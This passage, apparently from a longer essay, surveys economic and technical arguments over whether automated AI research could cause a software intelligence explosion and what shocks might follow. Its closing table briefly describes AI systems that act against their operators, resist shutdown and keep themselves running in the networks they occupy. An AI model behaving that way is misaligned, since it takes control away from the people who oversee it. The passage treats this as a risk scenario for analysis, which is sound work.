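Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and computing power at 1.3, while software efficiency improved at about 1.1. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. Combined inputs then grew at about 1.15 a year, slightly faster than software improved, which puts *r* at about 0.96. The choice of measure alone can therefore move *r* across the threshold.

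### Compute for experiments

Most new ideas in AI need testing, which takes computing power (compute). If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. How much that matters depends on how easily compute and research labour can replace each other, which is called the elasticity of substitution and usually written σ (sigma).

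In a bakery with one oven, a second baker may help a lot, but a tenth would hardly help, because the oven limits how many loaves they can bake. Labour and ovens are complements in this case, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In AI research, the elasticity would be above 1 if careful thought could replace most experiments, for instance by identifying in advance the few worth running.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects the loop. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs *r* above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have set off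 an explosion without any automation.

When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of the work. Ho and Whitfill used this case as a baseline. With compute at about two-thirds of research spending, they divided their estimates of *r* by three, which put all of them below 1. The estimate for language models fell from 1.89 to 0.63.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it. Taken at face value, this shift implies an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labour are easy substitutes.

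Their second calculation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose relative to wages. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two calculations use the same 27 yearly observations but lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible.

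The data cannot show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the real ratio varied much.

The answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but some inventions show their value only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to describe a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not keep making models larger to collect such gains. Tom Davidson accepts that this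 counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies reassess their progress every few months, which is too short a period for growth in scale to inflate their measured progress much.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the loop would produce more experiments as well as more researchers. This works if an experiment of a given size remains useful. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation assumes it does not, because better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful and experiments have to keep up with them.

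Even if compute and labour are complements, the maximum speed-up could be large. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold.

Suppose the pace of software progress jumps thirtyfold overnight, labour then adds nothing further, and β is 1. Software quality would double within a week, but every later doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The first five doublings would take less than seven months, compared with nearly two years at today's pace, and the sixth would take another seven months. Such a burst could still outpace defences, even though it would not be a sustained explosion.

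### Data, resistant tasks and long training runs

Much of the past improvement in AI may have come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, trained small models using these combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The result may not hold for the largest models, which use far more compute.

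If data matters this much, automated researchers that can only invent algorithms will achieve less than the historical record suggests. Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion. But some of the improvement in Patel and Han's data came from better ways of selecting and filtering text, which AI could develop.

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have already found a partial substitute, in which models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method suits AI research because a system can change code and measure whether it runs faster. It suits biology less because checking an answer may take several weeks of laboratory work.

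Tasks that resist automation could impose another limit. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on a project and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times faster. A hundredfold speedup would require AI to do at least 99% of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also say that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress.

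Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the fastest row of the table above, software quality would eventually double every 12 days, so there would be no time for a full training run between doublings. Developers could instead keep improving an existing model, or make training more efficient so that models reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

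### Efficiency and capability

The basic model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

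Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same limited amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

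Each of the two therefore has its own *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates *r* for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets an estimate of 3.45 for capability, well above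 the threshold.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges. Efficiency met its condition in 56 per cent of the trials and capability in 85 per cent, but both did so in only 49 per cent. The ranges reflect disagreement between published estimates, and the model might be wrong, so 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The result does show that an estimate based on only one condition would overstate the chances.

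Earlier models described what would happen once AI did all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of it, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. This shifts the debate to how fast automation is advancing, which researchers can measure now.

The weakest input is efficiency growth, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli cites one study that found a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and attributed all but a factor of about 2.6 to improvements whose benefits depend on model size. If only that factor of 2.6 counted, efficiency growth would fall far short of the threshold.

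The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so an explosion that passes both of Tadepalli's tests could still fail Whitfill and Wu's. But it doesn't account for the possibility that AI might become better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, which would make an explosion more likely.

### Measurements in 2026

In these models, the sign of a software explosion would be progress that accelerates while chips and human staff stay fixed. Nobody can observe that today, because the leading companies are adding both. Researchers can measure whether AI is doing more of the research and whether progress is accelerating, but they cannot easily show that the first is causing the second.

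Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. AI already wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, but the 26 per cent estimate covers much more than writing code.

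A share of 26 per cent does not imply a large acceleration. If staff handed over a quarter of their work and spent the time saved on the rest, they would get about 1.35 times as much done. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead. The rise from 1 per cent in March is more striking than the level, and a few more increases of that size would have Claude doing most of the work. But the figure cannot be used to estimate *r*, because it measures who does the research, not how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

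The most dramatic evidence of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

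Automated research is one possible cause, but the pseudonymous commentator gw suggests a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it had accumulated in the meantime.

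The earlier record fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz still thinks the data should increase confidence that progress is accelerating, but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison. If the backlog explains the drop, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If the loop explains the drop, loss should keep falling quickly even when compute grows more slowly. We have less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

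Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write code and solve problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss record, notes that loss does not depend on this second stage. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o only 127. Capabilities can therefore improve rapidly while loss stays flat, and a rapid fall in loss may not translate fully into what finished models can do.

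Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many tests of finished models into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when AI did little research unaided, so this acceleration is poor evidence for the loop.

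EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR concluded AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have adopted large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI. Progress at each company accelerated once, by about the same factor, with Anthropic's acceleration coming later. A self-reinforcing loop should produce repeated accelerations at the same company.

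The industry-wide index shows no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. METR presents this hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

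Test scores may also exaggerate how much research AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Tadepalli's estimate for capability depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on its length, so this gap alone would not undermine it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark projections imply. If that continued, people's share of the work would shrink more slowly than Tadepalli assumes.

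METR's evaluations of publicly available models point towards rapid growth in capabilities. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Better evidence would have to come largely from AI companies. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running automated researchers, because estimates of *r* depend on it. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make, which would directly test whether more thinking can replace experiments. But testing whether the results hold for the largest models would take as much compute as training one, which few organisations can afford.

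## Why do sceptics expect slower change?

Most sceptics accept that AI will keep improving, and some expect it to improve quickly. They doubt that AI can drive its own improvement for long, or that the improvements can spread from laboratories to the wider world fast enough to surprise people. The 2026 measurements are not enough to settle either question, so sceptics rely on a longer record of how research, economies and technologies have developed.

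### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives a four-step argument against the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

1. The claim requires AI's intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate, and to keep doing so until machines are far beyond people.
2. Such growth would be extraordinary, so believing in it requires extraordinary evidence.
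3. Four things make it unlikely: good ideas become harder to find, single bottlenecks can hold up a whole process, physical limits intervene, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.
4. The main philosophical defences of the claim, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not overcome these obstacles.

The argument depends heavily on the word "keep" in its first step, because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model that closely fitted the trend projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

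Thorstad argues that research grows harder over time, and compares discovery to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so artificial researchers will face it too.

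That is true, but chips kept improving for four decades because research effort grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Thorstad calls this growth in effort unsustainable, which is reasonable when the extra effort has to come from people. The explosion hypothesis assumes that better software supplies the extra researchers, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold for such an explosion.

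Part of Thorstad's evidence on bottlenecks is now dated. Thorstad suggested that programmers might already be close to the best achievable algorithms, since they had worked on search and neural networks for so long. But Ho and Whitfill's figure for recent software progress implies that efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, which would be surprising in a field near its limits. The physical constraints Thorstad describes, such as overheating circuits and transistors only ten times as wide as an atom, mostly concern chips. They would limit a loop that needs better hardware, but a loop confined to software can run on existing chips.

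The claim about intelligence and computing power is the most dated. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If transistor counts measured intelligence, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. Thorstad asked defenders of the singularity hypothesis for a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had produced one.

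METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, may now be an example of exponential growth in AI capability. Doubling every 131 days multiplies it by almost fifty in two years. This evidence is imperfect, since the computing power behind the models was also growing exponentially, and completing longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent. The older evidence against exponential growth, from players' ratings in chess and Go, was also weaker than it looked. Every 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in ratings means exponential growth in those odds.

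Thorstad is more persuasive on the fourth step. Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer would produce a proportionally more intelligent machine, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers.

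Bostrom's argument used a formula:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

If design effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, *I*, and the difficulty of improving it stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom obtained an explosion by assuming that difficulty falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to *I*². He based this on the historical doubling of computing capacity every 18 months under what he took to be roughly constant effort. But effort had not been constant, so chips were becoming harder to improve. If difficulty rose in proportion to *I*, it would cancel out the rising effort, and intelligence would grow by the same amount every year.

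### How much acceleration a shock needs

Even if Thorstad is right, the argument for a fallback may still hold, because it rests on a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Thorstad accepts that growing difficulty may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". In the earlier illustration, a tenfold speed-up lasting about a year was enough for the threat to arrive before the defence.

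Two defences of the singularity hypothesis argue for a weaker version of it. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author who posts as cdkg, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to affect safety.

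A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies share the same ideas and training. cdkg replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a gifted engineer. Ava's copies could retrain and specialise, while a company that kept hiring real engineers would have to accept weaker ones. The reader granted that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots. Both points seem right, and they suggest that copying researchers has diminishing returns. The standard model already allows for this through its exponent λ, but nobody has measured λ for a workforce of copies.

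*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, gives a mathematical reason to doubt the extreme versions of a singularity. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least some fixed time, for instance because training runs cannot be shortened any further, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round.

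Suppose the rounds in the halving series from the first part of the argument take twelve months, then six, three and one and a half, but can never take less than one month. Two years then contain five rounds instead of infinitely many. A year later there have been 17, and if each one doubles some capability, that capability has grown about 130,000-fold. These assumptions rule out Vinge's hundred-hour takeoff, but growth this fast could still cause a shock.

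### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus asked whether economic statistics show any sign of an approaching singularity, which he defined as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year. He observes that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014 without any obvious effect on the growth rate. He argues that this is because the economy also needs "stuff", such as labour, energy and materials.

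The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and stuff. If it is above 1, producers shift towards information as it gets cheaper, information makes up a growing share of what they use, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever is still scarce, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference. Nordhaus derived tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

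| What an approaching singularity would produce | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| A growing share of income going to capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
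| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology as a growing share of capital | Rising overall, though the share of computers had recently slipped | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus projected the two positive trends forward. Capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take twenty years, and growth takes off in his model at that level. Information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

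*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a 2026 draft by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, gives newer figures. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. That is a little slower than Nordhaus projected, though his series is a different one. At that rate the share would reach 80 per cent in about 2120. The draft also cites a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which would turn Nordhaus's ambiguous result into a negative one. His test on information technology most needs repeating, because his data end before the AI companies began spending heavily on chips and data centres.

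The newer figures therefore do not overturn his conclusion. The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2015, but they are a poor guide to shocks, such as what a laboratory might build in 2028, for two reasons. Extending a trend in a straight line assumes that it will not accelerate, which is the point in dispute. The tests also all use statistics for the whole economy, which may not change until long after a dangerous capability exists.

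Nordhaus himself saw why the past might be a poor guide. Cutting the pilots in a cockpit from two to one doubles the remaining pilot's productivity, but replacing the last pilot with a machine removes labour from the calculation altogether. No earlier technology did that across the economy.

### Weak links

Economists who expect slow change often point to "weak links", essential tasks that are hard to speed up. Suppose a building firm can design 40 houses a year, put up the frames of 12 and wire 10, so it completes 10. If AI lets it design 40,000, it still completes 10. If it then hires enough electricians to wire 20, it completes 12, because framing has become the weak link.

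Real economies are more flexible, since a firm can often make do with less of one input and more of another. Jones and Tonetti allow for this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If AI performs tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and does them infinitely well at no cost, total output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives this formula's results for software (about 2 per cent of the American economy), for all cognitive work (an estimated third), and for an economy in which only 5 per cent of the work remains.

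| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but 5 per cent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in their main estimates, so even unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But this result is very sensitive to σ, and it assumes that nothing else changes. The formula leaves out, for example, that office workers replaced by AI could retrain as electricians or nurses, adding labour where it still limits output.

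In their full model, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The leading sceptical economists' own model can therefore produce explosive growth, though it takes forty years.

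The historical estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. Nobody recorded which tasks firms automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when they were automated. They call this "heroic" measurement. When they halved the resulting automation rates, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. If the true rates were lower than estimated, future acceleration would be slower still.

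The record of past growth is stronger evidence for slow change. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of an economics journal, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics, the computer and the internet arrived. Desktop machines now have about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

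Those who expect faster growth mostly accept that weak links exist but think AI will remove them sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to this question of timing. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 and thinks so because automation will arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. Past growth cannot settle when weak links will be removed, because no past machine could take over most cognitive work.

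The fallback argument depends more on how weak links affect harm than on how they affect growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can badly harm the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

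Jones and Tonetti's formula can also be used to estimate the effect of losing software. With σ at 0.3, making software infinitely productive raises output by about 1 per cent, while an attack that destroyed nine tenths of the economy's software, with nothing to replace it, would cut output by about half. With σ at 0.5, the same attack would cut output by about 15 per cent, roughly seven times the gain from infinitely productive software at that σ. These are rough illustrations, since firms could fall back on paper and telephones for some tasks, though only where somebody has kept them. An economist who expects weak links to restrain growth therefore has reason to worry about shocks even if growth is only 2 per cent.

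### Invention and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Invention may be very fast, but adoption is limited by how quickly institutions can change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the factory around it, and a hospital that wants to let AI make medical decisions has to deal with regulators, lawsuits and the risk of harmful mistakes.

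This is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals, schools and courts. It applies less to the AI companies, which have a strong incentive to adopt their own tools immediately and don't need a regulator's permission. It doesn't apply to criminals, because someone attacking a hospital can use a tool that fails nine times in ten, while the hospital must show that a system is safe before relying on it.

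Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the dangers of misuse and propose to address them through resilience. They doubt that anyone can make a model that cannot be used harmfully, since whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. They therefore want most of the protection to come from elsewhere, such as defences against hacking and biological attack, incident reporting, and protection for whistle-blowers. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because a society that depends on a few providers can be harmed by fewer failures.

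Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of the sudden-shock story, recommend preparing to limit damage. Their reasons do not depend on a singularity. People cannot predict how a general technology will go wrong, and measures that reduce the harm are useful under many predictions. This reasoning supports backup communications and tested recovery plans much better than it supports refuges, which the two do not propose. It also weakens any claim by singularity believers that only their forecast justifies preparing.

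Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is more optimistic and thinks gradual change is manageable. As *Why They Disagree*, which extracts arguments from podcast interviews, reconstructs his argument, technological breakthroughs have always produced countermeasures, and advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. On this view, if somebody builds an AI to manipulate people, the targets' own AI assistants will filter it out like spam.

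The same analysis compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. They agree about the current state of the technology and how bad human extinction would be, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A fallback is directly relevant to the question of recovery because it is meant to make more failures recoverable.

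### Jumps in past technologies

If technologies rarely jump ahead of their trends, there is reason to expect that AI won't either. AI Impacts tested whether such jumps are rare in its investigation of discontinuous progress. It collected suggested examples of sudden advances, chose a measurable quantity for each, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and searched the historical data for jumps. It measured the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

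Researchers examined nearly forty technological trends. Ten events clearly produced a sudden jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate in at least one trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

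About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. That probably overstates how common jumps are, since the researchers looked for trends where people suspected one. A large jump may also have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was far larger than any earlier ship, but it failed as a passenger liner. The jump that came with nuclear weapons did have large effects.

The record therefore moderately supports the sceptics. Jumps equal to a century of progress have happened, but they are unusual, and a forecaster who ignored them would be right about most technologies in most years. The investigation does not cover steep but smooth progress, which can also outpace a defence.

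### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of speed

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from the next two years to the next century, partly because they concern different things. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from a panel of AI experts and from superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, gave much earlier dates in the autumn, as the *Free Press Journal* and *Digg* reported. The table compares these forecasts with the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

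| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly the thinking that a typical person can do | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
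| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Some of the gap exists because the forecasts use different milestones. A system could match a typical person at most kinds of thinking in 2028 and still be worse than a good barrister or architect in 2040, so Legg and the panel might both be right. Hassabis's milestone is closer to the panel's, so their disagreement looks genuine. Laboratory leaders see models before the public does, but they also raise money on the promise of those models. The panel has less to gain from predicting an early date, though it gave its answers in April and May, before an eventful six months.

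Sarma and colleagues report that definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts have also been unstable. Between two surveys a year apart, the surveyed researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

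None of these dates is a forecast of takeoff speed. One person might expect human-level AI in 2029, followed by decades of gradual improvement. Another might not expect it until 2050 but think it would then surpass everyone within a week. The second person has a stronger reason to prepare for a shock, even though they expect human-level AI later.

Fewer surveys cover the speed of change. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences what would follow if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty.

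Survey respondents also assessed the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this "about an even chance" of being broadly correct. The answers predate ChatGPT, and the respondents were experts in machine learning with no special knowledge of economic growth. Still, their answers suggest that more than a fringe takes sudden acceleration seriously, and that the field does not regard it as settled.

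If the 20 per cent figure replaces the illustrative 50 per cent chance of sharp acceleration in the earlier formula, and the other values stay the same, the benefit of a fallback falls from 1.25 percentage points to 0.5. Scepticism on this scale weakens the argument but does not refute it, and the result now depends more heavily on whether people could survive the shocks.

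## What form could the shocks take, and have any been seen?

The shocks could take at least six forms. Chan and colleagues describe most of the mechanisms in the table below, but there are no agreed figures for speed or duration, so those entries are rough judgements.

| Shock | Trigger | Onset | What stops working | For how long | What would have to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass cyberattack on infrastructure | Attackers use AI to disable many utilities at once | Minutes to days | Power, water, payments, phones | Days to weeks, or months if equipment is wrecked | Skill at sabotaging physical equipment, on a large scale |
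| Break in common cryptography | Somebody finds a practical attack and uses it | Days, once the method spreads | Secure websites, payments, trusted software updates | Months to years, until systems switch | Mathematical discovery |
| Engineered pandemic | A deliberate or accidental release | Weeks | Hospitals, then any service short of staff | One to several years | Pathogen design, relative to vaccine production |
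| Conflict over an AI lead | A state strikes because it fears a rival's progress | Hours to days | Whatever the two sides attack, and trade between them | Weeks to decades | Military capability, or a rival's expectation of it |
| AI outside human control | Systems act against their operators' wishes and resist shutdown | Days, perhaps after a long hidden phase | The networks they occupy, and whatever people switch off to stop them | Days to permanently | AI's ability to act alone and keep itself running |
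| Abrupt economic disruption | Firms replace many workers within a year or two | Months | Wages, tax revenue, lending | Years | Adoption as well as invention |

A cyberattack breaks only machines and a pandemic harms only people. An economic collapse can leave both intact while millions of people lose the means to buy food. A grain store might help in a long power cut, but people who have lost their wages while food is still plentiful need money.

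Some harms that worry researchers are not on the list. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gradual loss of human influence, in which people delegate more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. This loss could be permanent without ever being sudden. Chan and colleagues also warn that a few people with secret access to advanced systems could seize power. Such a coup might be very sudden, but it would not cut off the electricity supply, so spare generators would not help.

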